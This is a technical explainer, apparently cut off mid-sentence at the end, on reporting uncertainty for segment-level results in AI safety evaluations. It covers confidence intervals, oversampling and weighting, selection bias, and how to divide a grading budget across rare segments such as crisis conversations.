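# Reporting uncertainty for subgroup results in AI safety evaluations

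## Segments, oversampling and margins of error

An AI safety evaluation estimates how often an AI system behaves unsafely. For a chatbot, an evaluator usually collects conversations, has a grader (a person or another AI model) label each reply as safe or unsafe, and reports the share of unsafe replies. Many evaluators also report that share separately for segments, which are parts of the system's use such as one language, one product, teenage users, or people asking about medication. A segment's traffic share is the fraction of all real use that belongs to it.

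An ordinary sample of conversations contains very few from a segment with a small share of traffic, so that segment's result rests on little evidence. Evaluators can make the result more precise by oversampling, which means deliberately giving the segment a larger share of the sample than it has of real use. But the pooled data then no longer resemble real use, and results for smaller groups may still be far less certain than the headline figure. Survey statisticians have worked on both problems for decades, and AI evaluators can take much of what they need from that work.

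### Why evaluators report results by segment

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a disaggregated evaluation as one that assesses and reports a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The groups need not be demographic, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses the term for results by task type, product line or user segment.

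The case for reporting results by subgroup is mostly arithmetic, because an average over all users is largely an average over the biggest group. Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example in which a test set has 90 items from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong scores 90% accuracy but is useless to group B. Gaps in real systems are smaller but easy to find. In one evaluation that Barocas and colleagues review, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech-recognition systems and found much higher word error rates for Black speakers than for white speakers. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

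Some of the segments that matter most in safety work are also among the rarest. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports more than 800 million regular users, so even that small share would be more than a million people a week.

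A simple random sample, in which every message has the same chance of selection, would contain very few messages from rare segments. The expected number of messages from a segment is the sample size times the segment's share of traffic. At OpenAI's rates, 3,000 random messages would include one or two with signs of suicidal thinking and probably none with signs of psychosis or mania, which is too few to estimate a failure rate for either segment.

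Segments also shrink quickly when evaluators define them by several attributes at once. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were female, 620 were female and over 80, and only 6 were female, over 80 and Hispanic. Combining gender, age and race or ethnicity gave 32 groups, of which 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. Analysts tend to drop groups this small or merge them into an "other" category whose members may have little in common, so a serious failure in one small group can go unnoticed. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing model performance across subgroups, lets users set a minimum size below which it ignores a group.

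### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 randomly chosen conversations and finds 20 unsafe replies. The estimate is 20%, but a different random 100 from the same traffic might have given 16% or 25%. The standard error measures this variation. It is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples, or roughly how far a typical estimate falls from the true value by chance.

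For a simple proportion the formula takes only a few steps. Score each unsafe reply as 1 and each safe reply as 0. If the true unsafe rate is *p*, a single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent scores has that variance divided by *n*, and the standard error is its square root. Since the evaluator does not know *p*, the observed share, written *p̂*, takes its place:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

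In the example this is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100, or 0.04, which is 4 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range that an evaluator computes from the sample by a method that, over repeated samples, captures the true value 95% of the time. The textbook version for a proportion is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that estimates from large samples approximately follow. 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The margin of error is half the width of this symmetric interval, so here it is 1.96 × 4, or about 7.8 points. The evaluator would report 20%, with an interval from about 12% to 28%.

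The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it requires four times as many labels. In the example, grading 400 conversations instead of 100 would cut the margin from 7.8 points to 3.9. The sample size in this formula is the number of graded conversations in the segment itself, so grading thousands of conversations about cooking and homework would not reduce the margin for conversations about self-harm.

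Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If an evaluator drew 1,000 fresh samples from the same traffic and computed a 95% interval from each, about 950 of those intervals should contain the true unsafe rate. Kawano and colleagues treat the true rate in a segment as a fixed quantity and require a valid interval to cover it at the stated rate over repeated samples while staying as narrow as possible. Not every method labeled 95% meets this standard. The textbook formula does poorly when a segment has few graded conversations or almost no failures, so small segments need special intervals.

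Margins of error matter most when they are wide. Barocas and colleagues point out that the simplest way to compare groups, computing a single number for each, ignores the randomness in the evaluation data and can mislead. Measured unsafe rates of 4% and 8% could reflect a large difference between two segments or none at all if each rate is based on only a few conversations.

### What a 95% interval leaves open

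Even statisticians often misread confidence intervals. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) blamed this partly on the concepts themselves, which have no interpretation that is "at once simple, intuitive, correct, and foolproof".

The most common mistake is to read a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 28% as meaning that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between those two numbers. The 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if the sampling were repeated many times. Any particular interval either contains the true rate or doesn't. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* illustrates this with an artificial procedure that captures the true value half the time but sometimes produces an empty interval, which cannot contain the true value. Ordinary safety data rarely produce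 intervals this odd, but an evaluator may still have other reasons to doubt a particular interval. In a published exchange with Greenland, Gelman noted that there can be good reasons to think the true effect lies outside the interval. An evaluator is in a similar position after finding no failures in a small sample from a segment where the system has a long record of failing.

A confidence interval covers only one source of error. In *meval*, it quantifies the uncertainty from testing the model on a small sample rather than the whole population. The interval will not widen to account for mislabeled replies or a sample drawn from the wrong conversations.

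Kawano and colleagues showed that a biased selection of conversations can badly distort segment results. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which users had rated every response, so the true average rating in each of 63 segments was known. They then drew samples that picked up responses users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, and analysed them as if they were random. Something similar happens when human reviewers mostly see conversations that drew a complaint or an automatic flag. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed but the bias persisted, and the coverage of the supposed 95% intervals fell well below 95%. They recommend starting from a probability sample, in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances may differ from unit to unit, so a properly designed oversample qualifies.

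A tight result for the whole system does not carry over to its parts. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested a system for suppressing intensive-care alarms under a statistical guarantee that limited the overall risk of an unsafe suppression to 5%. The overall risk stayed within that limit in all three runs of the experiment. Recordings without a usable pulse signal made up 6% of the evaluations. Their risk was 2.6 times that of complete recordings (16 of 213 against 180 of 6,133) and exceeded the limit in two of the three runs. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest because the same events recur across runs, and in the worst run the interval for the smaller group ran from 3.8% to 18.1%. The higher risk in this group did not violate the guarantee, which applied only to the average across all recordings.

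### Oversampling and the two questions it serves

Oversampling comes from survey research. According to *Oversampling in Panel Surveys* (1994), a US Census Bureau paper, it disproportionately increases a sub-population's sample size to reduce the variance of key statistics for that group. Public-health surveys depend on it. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey of 2011–2014 oversampled Hispanic, Black and Asian people, some people on low incomes, and people aged 80 and over to get more precise estimates for each group, according to *Overview and quality assurance for the oral health component*. A survey of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender health might draw 20% of its sample from a group that makes up 4% of the population.

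Oversampling can look like rigging to readers who are new to it, and the Pew Research Center's *Oversampling is used to study small groups, not bias poll results* answered that suspicion during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In March 2016, a Pew survey of 2,254 people included 291 Hispanic respondents, or 13%, close to the Hispanic share of the population. For a June survey, Pew wanted to study Hispanic opinion in more depth, so it interviewed 543 Hispanic people out of 2,245, or 24%. It kept the total almost the same by interviewing fewer people from the rest of the population, and it weighted Hispanic respondents back down to their true share before reporting figures for the whole country.

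The gain from oversampling can be much larger for a very small group. Wyoming has 0.2% of the US population. Pew Research Center interviewed 316 Wyoming residents for its 2014 religion survey, and estimated that it would have reached only 63 without oversampling. On a question that splits people evenly, the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 12 points for 63 people and about 5.5 points for 316.

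AI evaluators have faced the same shortage. In the Gender Shades study, which Barocas and colleagues discuss, researchers aimed to test commercial gender classifiers on women with darker skin. These women made up only 7.4% of the images in one standard face dataset and 4.4% in another, so the researchers built a new dataset from photographs on six countries' parliamentary websites, with roughly equal representation by skin tone and gender. All three classifiers had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. The balanced dataset suits that comparison well, but it could not show how often the classifiers err across their actual customers' photographs, which the study did not need to measure.

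An evaluator may want to know how often a system fails within a segment or how often it fails overall. The failure rate within a segment doesn't depend on the segment's share of traffic. The rarity of crises, for example, doesn't make the system safer for a person in crisis. To estimate this rate, the evaluator needs enough randomly chosen conversations from the segment, which oversampling supplies. The overall failure rate does depend on traffic shares, so the evaluator must weight each oversampled segment by its share of real use before reporting any combined figure.

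Some safety tests use deliberately hard conversations, which makes them useful for tracking improvement between versions but not for estimating how often a model fails in use. OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, and its automated graders rated 91% of the responses compliant with the behaviour it wanted, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it stated that the error rates were not representative of average production traffic. The remaining 9% therefore doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT fails people who raise suicide, or users in general. An oversample also takes more conversations from the rare segment, but it selects them at random and so includes easy ones.

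### The running example

The calculations in the following sections use the same invented data. A chatbot's traffic falls into three segments: general chat, health advice and crisis conversations. An evaluator draws 1,000 conversations at random from each segment, and a grader labels one reply in each conversation as safe or unsafe.

| Segment | Traffic share | Conversations graded | Unsafe replies | Unsafe rate within the segment |
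|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 95% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Health advice | 4% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| Crisis conversations | 1% | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |

The example's health share is realistic, since OpenAI reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare. Its crisis share is higher than OpenAI's estimates, although those count messages and the example counts conversations. Even with this higher share, a simple random sample of 3,000 conversations would have contained only about 30 crisis conversations, compared with 1,000 in the evaluator's oversample.

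## Deciding what population the result describes

In the running example, the 8% unsafe rate for crisis conversations is a rate per conversation, based on one reply from each, over the weeks the logs cover. It does not measure the share of people in crisis who received an unsafe reply, or the share of crisis conversations containing any unsafe reply. An evaluator has to choose which of these to estimate before sampling, because the choice determines which records to draw and which interval to compute.

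### The unit, the period and the segment

An evaluator can count replies, conversations, users or exposures. An exposure is one person seeing a piece of output once, so a reply that its recipient forwards to 20 people counts as one reply and 21 exposures.

Rates per conversation and per user diverge when a few people use a system heavily. Suppose a small service has 100 users in a week, and an evaluator grades every conversation, marking it unsafe if any reply in it is unsafe.

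| Users | Conversations each | Total conversations | Unsafe conversations | Users with at least one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 light users | 2 | 180 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 heavy users | 82 | 820 | 32 | 2 |
| All 100 | | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |

The unsafe rate is 5% per conversation, but 20% of users had at least one unsafe conversation. Averaging each user's own unsafe rate gives 9.4%, because 18 light users had a rate of 1 in 2, two heavy users had a rate of 16 in 82, and the rest had none. Heavy users account for 82% of conversations, so they largely determine the 5% figure, but they are only a tenth of users, and the other two figures count each user equally.

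The sampling method has to match the figure the evaluator wants. An evaluator who draws conversations at random estimates the 5%. One who draws users at random and grades one random conversation from each estimates the 9.4%, unless they weight each conversation by the number of conversations its user had. To estimate the 20%, the evaluator has to grade every conversation of each sampled user.

Real figures show similar gaps. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. OpenAI's two figures for suicide are harder to compare because only the message figure also counts implicit signs.

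The length of the period matters most for per-user rates. If each conversation independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, someone who has ten conversations a week has about a 10% chance of at least one unsafe conversation in a week and about 33% in four weeks. The per-conversation rate is 1% over either period. A long period may also span a change to the system. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and estimated that the update cut undesired responses in challenging mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. A single rate for September and October 2025 would have combined results from both models.

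The evaluator needs to define segments in a way that can be applied to all traffic, in order to calculate each segment's share. The evaluator should also specify whether a segment consists of people or conversations. A segment of teenage users includes their homework questions, whereas a crisis segment usually includes only the conversations about the crisis. If the evaluator plans to combine segments into an overall rate, the segments must not overlap. OpenAI's risk categories do overlap, because some messages show signs of more than one risk. In the running example, someone might ask about painkiller doses while hinting at self-harm. Counting that conversation under both health advice and crisis would make the shares add up to more than 100%, so the evaluator needs a rule, such as counting any conversation that fits both only as crisis.

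### A fixed set of prompts or all prompts like them

Many evaluations use a list of test prompts instead of logged traffic. The result can then describe the system's performance either on that list or on all the similar prompts the list might have contained. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

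The two estimates can be the same number, but they need different intervals. If the prompts are fixed, the only chance variation comes from the model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the prompts stand in for a wider population, a different list might also have been easier or harder. Suppose an evaluator runs each of *m* prompts *r* times, and the model fails on prompt *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. Let *W* be the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), which measures variation within prompts, and let *B* be the variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* between prompts. The squared standard errors are

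$$SE^2_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{W}{mr}, \qquad SE^2_{\text{wider}} = \frac{W}{mr} + \frac{B}{m}$$

For example, if a model fails half the time on 20 of 100 prompts and never fails on the other 80, its average failure rate is 10%, *W* is 0.05 and *B* is 0.04. With ten runs per prompt, the margin of error is about 1.4 points for the fixed list and 4.2 points for the wider population. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 replies as independent would get 1.9 points, which is too wide for the fixed list and far too narrow for the wider population. Reducing the margin for the wider population below 3.9 points requires more prompts, because more runs leave *B*/*m* unchanged.

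*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% on that benchmark every time, so there is no sampling error, but the usual formula still gives a margin of error. Ye also cites Zhou and colleagues, who found that in repeated runs of coding problems, the interval from pooled replies was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide for new ones.

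With one run per prompt, the ordinary formula suits the wider population and overstates the uncertainty for the fixed list of prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, illustrates this with GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. It also warns that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not across the wider population. The full study evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks and tried a statistical model that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. This approach gave narrower intervals for accuracy across the wider population but required more assumptions about the questions.

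Two tasks can have the same average score but different splits between *W* and *B*. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. The models were more consistent on each question in the task about tables of data than in the one about logical fallacies, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeated runs would therefore do more to narrow the interval for generalized accuracy on the fallacies task.

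The choice of population depends on the claim. A fixed list is appropriate for comparing two models on the same published prompts. A claim about what the model would do with other prompts requires both the wider interval and some reason to believe that the list resembles a random draw from those prompts.

Logged traffic is different because the wider population actually exists. Kawano and colleagues treat all the conversations in an evaluation period as a finite population and the graded ones as a sample from it. Grading every conversation would leave no sampling error for that period. A claim about next month's traffic would still require assuming that users and the system will stay much the same.

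### Why the chances of selection must be known

Weights work because the evaluator knows how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. A conversation with a 1 in 200 chance of selection gets a weight of 200. Over repeated samples, it appears one time in 200 and counts for 200 when it does, so on average it counts once. Because this holds for every conversation, the weighted total is correct on average, however the failures are distributed. The evaluator can't compute a weight if the chance of selection is unknown, and no weight can correct for leaving out conversations that had no chance of selection.

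Intervals depend on known chances too, because the chances define what it means to repeat the sampling.

A probability sample also lets an evaluator choose whether to describe the sample or the population. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict diabetes using the 2021–2023 round of the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. They scored it on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking of patients. The model scored 0.782 on the sample as drawn, which oversampled some groups, and 0.809 after weighting to the US population. The intervals overlap, so the gap is uncertain, but only the weighted score describes the US population.

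Kawano and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to show that even a small selection bias can make an interval unreliable. PRISM contains 68,371 responses that 1,500 participants rated from 1 to 100. Participants compared several responses at a time and chose one to continue with. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and the others averaged 54.1. Kawano and colleagues deliberately undersampled the chosen responses, drawing them at 0.54 times the rate of the others, and repeated the draw 100 times. When the sample was 5% of the data, the correlation between a response's rating and its presence in the sample was only about 0.03. Kawano and colleagues describe the resulting bias as typical of online opt-in survey panels.

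These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that the bias lowers the average by nearly four points. The sampling formula implies that participants chose about 40% of the responses, which would make the true average about 65. Chosen responses would make up only about 26% of the biased sample, so its average would be about 61.

A gap of this size is enough to explain the fall in coverage, and collecting more labels doesn't close it. With a bias of 3.7 points and a standard error of 2.5 points, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 68% of the time. That standard error is about the typical error of a plain segment average when Kawano and colleagues sampled 10% of PRISM at random. If the evaluator collected enough labels to halve the standard error, coverage would drop to about 16%. With random samples from each segment, the plain averages had 95.0% coverage at a 10% sample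 and 94.8% at 20%.

An automated judge doesn't correct a biased sample. Prediction-powered inference uses a judge to score every response and a smaller set of human labels to correct the judge's errors. The correction fails if the judge's errors on the labeled responses aren't representative of its errors overall. In PRISM, the judge's scores differed by about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the users' ratings differed by about 28, so the judge's scores didn't capture most of the difference that drove the selection. The smoothing models in the same paper also assume a probability sample. An evaluator can't rule out this bias by inspecting the labels, because they contain no information about the unlabeled responses.

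### Red-team prompts, complaints and flagged conversations

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that it often serves as an "existence proof", which produces examples of undesirable behavior without trying to count them. One verified transcript is enough to prove that a failure can happen, whoever wrote the prompt, but comparing attack success rates (the share of attempts that succeed) requires more evidence. For these comparisons, the paper recommends defining exactly what each rate estimates and checking that compliance with each prompt would be harmful.

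Suppose a red team writes 300 prompts and gets 60 unsafe replies. The failure rate is 20%, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That margin can describe how the result would vary if the same team wrote another 300 prompts in the same way, as long as the prompts are close to independent draws from what the team might write. If the evaluator instead runs the same 300 prompts repeatedly, a narrower interval can describe the model's failure rate on exactly those prompts. Neither interval estimates how often the system fails in deployment, where most people aren't attacking it, and writing more prompts would narrow the margin without fixing this.

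Hard test sets may not measure relative improvement in real use either. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes safety tests built around cases that the company's existing models did not yet handle well. The next table compares the drop in noncompliant responses on these tests, calculated from OpenAI's published scores, with the drop OpenAI estimated in production traffic.

| Area | Noncompliant on hard test, before and after | Reduction on hard test | Estimated reduction in traffic |
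|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mental health | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

In two of the three areas, results improved much more on the test than in traffic. One possible reason is selection, since a test built from cases the old model failed gives that model an unusually bad starting score. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's traffic estimate for self-harm also reflects other safeguards, but it is a reason not to assume that real use improved by the same percentage as a hard test.

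User complaints distort rates even more. Suppose 1% of 100,000 conversations are unsafe, and users report 10% of the unsafe conversations and 0.1% of the safe ones. Reviewers would receive about 100 unsafe conversations and 99 safe ones, so they would find an unsafe rate of about 50%. Comparing complaints across segments would also be unreliable, because people in one segment may be much less likely to report a bad reply than people in another.

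If the evaluator has a complete list of the conversations that an automatic classifier flagged, a random draw from that list is a probability sample of flagged traffic, and its interval is valid for that traffic. The unflagged conversations had no chance of selection, so the result doesn't cover failures that the classifier missed. To include those failures, the evaluator also has to draw some unflagged conversations at random.

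### Traffic shares and their errors

If the logs record which product handled each conversation, the evaluator can calculate each product's share of traffic by counting. A share that depends on what was said, such as the share of crisis conversations, has to come from a classifier or from people labeling a random sample of traffic. If reviewers found 100 crisis conversations in a random sample of 10,000, the estimated share would be 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

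A classifier can label far more traffic, but false positives swamp rare segments. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the true crisis share is 1%, and a classifier catches 90% of crisis conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 0.9% of traffic correctly and 0.99% wrongly, for an apparent share of 1.89%, almost twice the true share. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

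$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}} = \frac{0.0189 - 0.01}{0.90 - 0.01} = 0.01$$

The correction is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the evaluator assumed 0.5% when the true rate was 1%, the corrected share would be about 1.6%.

Shares also become outdated when users change their habits or a company changes its product. For example, OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A company that reports results by model would then see the crisis share of each model's traffic change, even if users behaved as before.

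An error in a segment's share affects some figures more than others. Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses a crisis share of 1%, but the true share is 2% and general chat's share is one percentage point smaller than the evaluator thinks. The unsafe rate within the crisis segment is still 8%. But a million conversations include 20,000 crisis conversations instead of 10,000, so the expected number with an unsafe reply is 1,600 instead of 800. General chat has 10,000 fewer conversations and about 100 fewer unsafe replies. The overall unsafe rate is therefore higher by about 700 per million, or 0.07 percentage points, which is the error in the share multiplied by the difference between the two segments' unsafe rates, 0.01 × (8% − 1%). The overall rate barely changes, but the evaluator's estimate of the number of crisis conversations with an unsafe reply is half what it should be.

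This calculation assumes that the 1,000 graded conversations represent the whole crisis segment. If the evaluator set the segment's share at 1% because a classifier had missed half of the crisis conversations, the missed ones might be subtler, and the system might handle them worse. Both the 8% and the share would then be uncertain.

If the shares are unknown, the evaluator can still report each segment separately. In the running example, the overall rate could be anywhere between 1% and 8%, depending on the mix of traffic. If the evaluator can estimate a plausible range for the shares, calculating the overall rate at both ends of that range is more useful than giving a single figure based on a guess.

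## Dividing the sample between common and rare segments

When the number of labels is fixed, labeling more conversations from one segment leaves fewer labels for the others. An evaluator should therefore decide how wide a margin of error is acceptable for each segment before dividing the labels among them.

### The sample size for a chosen margin

Rearranging the formula for the margin of error gives the number of conversations that a segment needs:

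$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Here *m* is the margin the evaluator wants and *p* is a guess at the segment's unsafe rate. For crisis conversations, with a rate near 8% and a margin of 2 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.0736 / 0.0004, or about 707. A 1-point margin would take about 2,830 conversations.

The 707 conversations would give a margin of 2.6 points if the true rate were 15%, and 1.4 points if it were 4%. An evaluator with no idea of the rate can assume 50%, which gives the largest required sample, 2,401 conversations.

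A 2-point margin would be useless for general chat, where the rate is only 1%. For rates this low, a target for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, is more helpful. The required sample size is (1 − *p*)/*p* divided by the square of the target. A target of 25% requires 184 crisis conversations, 518 about health and 1,584 from general chat. Each of these samples would contain about 15 unsafe replies, because relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures found. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (2012) describes a numerical method for finding the smallest total sample that meets such targets for every segment and for the overall figure.

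A rare segment may have fewer than 707 conversations in the whole evaluation period. Sampling error shrinks as the sample includes more of the segment's logged conversations. The correction multiplies the variance by (*N* − *n*)/*N*, where *N* is the number of conversations in the segment and *n* is the number sampled. If the log held 2,000 crisis conversations, grading about 523 would achieve the 2-point margin, but only for a claim about that period.

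### Four rules for dividing 3,000 conversations

Let *W<sub>h</sub>* be the traffic share of segment *h*, let *S<sub>h</sub>* be the standard deviation of its scores, which is the square root of *p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*), and let *H* be the number of segments. Four common rules for dividing *n* conversations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Proportional:}\quad & n_h = n\,W_h \\
\text{Neyman:}\quad & n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_k W_k S_k} \\
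\text{Square root:}\quad & n_h = n\,\frac{\sqrt{W_h}}{\sum_k \sqrt{W_k}} \\
\text{Equal:}\quad & n_h = \frac{n}{H}
\end{aligned}
$$

Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, gives the smallest possible margin for the overall rate. Each segment contributes *W<sub>h</sub>*²*S<sub>h</sub>*²/*n<sub>h</sub>* to the variance of that rate, so one more label in the segment reduces the variance by about *W<sub>h</sub>*²*S<sub>h</sub>*²/*n<sub>h</sub>*². Moving labels to segments where this reduction is larger helps until the reduction is the same in every segment. The sample sizes are then proportional to share times standard deviation. If the formula gives a segment more conversations than it has, the evaluator can grade the whole segment and divide the remaining labels among the others by the same rule. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026)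 includes a proof that covers this case.

The next table applies the four rules to the running example, assuming true unsafe rates of 1%, 3% and 8%. All margins are in percentage points.

| Rule | General chat | Health advice | Crisis | Overall margin | Health margin | Crisis margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proportional | 2,850 | 120 | 30 | 0.38 | 3.1 | 9.7 |
| Neyman | 2,725 | 197 | 78 | 0.37 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
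| Square root | 2,294 | 471 | 235 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.59 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

These margins use the normal approximation, which is poor for 30 crisis conversations with two or three expected failures. Even so, the crisis margin is wider than the failure rate, so the proportional sample gives very little information about how often the model fails in crises.

Compared with proportional division, the square-root rule here gives the crisis segment almost eight times as many conversations and general chat about a fifth fewer, which barely widens the overall margin. Equal division makes the crisis margin half as wide as it is under the square-root rule, but the overall margin becomes more than 1.5 times as wide as under proportional division.

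### Choosing between the rules

Proportional division requires no guess about failure rates. Kalton, Brick and Lê show in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design* that it estimates the overall figure at least as precisely as a simple random sample of the same size, provided the segments are large. Each sampled conversation also represents the same number of real ones, which simplifies unplanned breakdowns.

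Neyman allocation suits an evaluator who cares only about the overall rate. In the running example it barely improves on proportional division, because general chat gets most of the sample under both methods. The improvement can be larger when common segments have very different failure rates. Kalton and colleagues point out that the variance of a proportion changes little between 20% and 80%, from 0.16 to 0.25, so many household surveys can ignore the difference. Safety failures are usually much rarer than 20%, and at low rates the variance is nearly proportional to the rate. The variance is more than seven times as large for crisis conversations as for general chat.

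Equal division is the natural choice when an evaluator wants to publish a separate result for each segment or compare segments. The square-root rule is a compromise between equal and proportional division, and has some justification in the statistical literature. Molefe and Clark's *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* describes a method by Longford that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors, in which a segment's weight is its size raised to a power *q* between 0 and 2. If the evaluator leaves the overall rate out of the sum, uses ordinary averages and assumes equal standard deviations, the best sample sizes are proportional to *W<sub>h</sub>* raised to the power *q*/2. Setting *q* to 0 gives equal division, 1 gives the square-root rule and 2 gives proportional division. The square-root rule therefore fits the view that a segment matters in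 proportion to its traffic.

Bankier's power allocation of 1988 gives nearly the same sample sizes as the square-root rule. In the version that Keto and Pahkinen (2015) present, a segment's sample size is proportional to its coefficient of variation times the square root of its total. If the total is the number of unsafe replies, the sample size is proportional to the square root of *W<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*). In the running example, no segment's sample differs from the square-root rule by more than about ten conversations.

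Another compromise, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, makes sample sizes proportional to the square root of *W<sub>h</sub>*² + 1/*H*². Kalton and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical survey of 5,000 households in eight provinces, the smallest with 2% of the population. Proportional division gives the smallest province 100 households, equal division 625 and Kish's rule 411. If the provinces have similar averages and variances, the variance of the national estimate is 77% higher under equal division than under proportional division, and 22% higher under Kish's rule. In the running example, Kish's rule would assign 597 conversations to the crisis segment, giving a margin of 2.2 points for that segment and 0.44 points overall.

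An evaluator who needs a specific margin for one segment can set aside enough conversations for that segment first, then divide the rest by the square-root rule. For example, a 2-point margin for crises requires 707 conversations. Dividing the other 2,293 between general chat and health advice by the square-root rule gives a margin of 1.7 points for health and 0.43 points overall.

The square-root rule widens the overall margin of error more as the number of rare segments grows. Suppose general chat had 80% of traffic and 20 other segments had 1% each, with similar failure rates in all of them. The rule would give general chat 31% of the sample, and the overall margin would be about 46% wider than under proportional division.

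The mathematically optimal design can also leave out the smallest segments. Molefe (2022) reports several studies in which the best design for estimates that borrow information across areas sometimes took no sample from the smallest areas. Simpler designs that sampled every area came close to the optimum. For safety work, a minimum sample in every segment is worth the small loss, because an evaluator with no labels from a segment can't find out whether that segment differs from the rest.

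### Guessing failure rates before measuring them

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the evaluation is supposed to measure. An evaluator can estimate these rates from tests of an earlier version of the system or from a pilot, a small first sample from every segment. Moderate errors in the estimates widen the overall margin only slightly. If the evaluator guessed 2% for general chat instead of 1%, the overall margin would still be 0.37 points, although the crisis sample would fall from 78 to 57.

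A small pilot can cause a much more serious error. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, there is a 61% chance that 50 general-chat conversations contain no unsafe reply. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further labels to general chat, which makes up 95% of traffic. The pilot would need about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one unsafe reply. A safeguard that needs fewer labels is to add one imaginary safe reply and one imaginary unsafe reply to each segment's pilot results, which turns 0 out of 50 into 1 out of 52.

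Simply pooling the pilot with the main sample makes the estimated rates slightly too low on average, because a segment that looked safe in the pilot by luck receives few further labels to correct that impression. The evaluator can avoid this bias by deciding before the pilot how much weight each stage will get in the final estimate.

Two studies of AI evaluation tried using a model to make the guesses instead. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many datasets from small labeled samples. They sorted the images into ten groups by predicted accuracy and compared ways of dividing the labels among the groups. Proportional division consistently matched or beat simple random sampling, with about a tenth of the mean squared error on some datasets and no gain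 on others.

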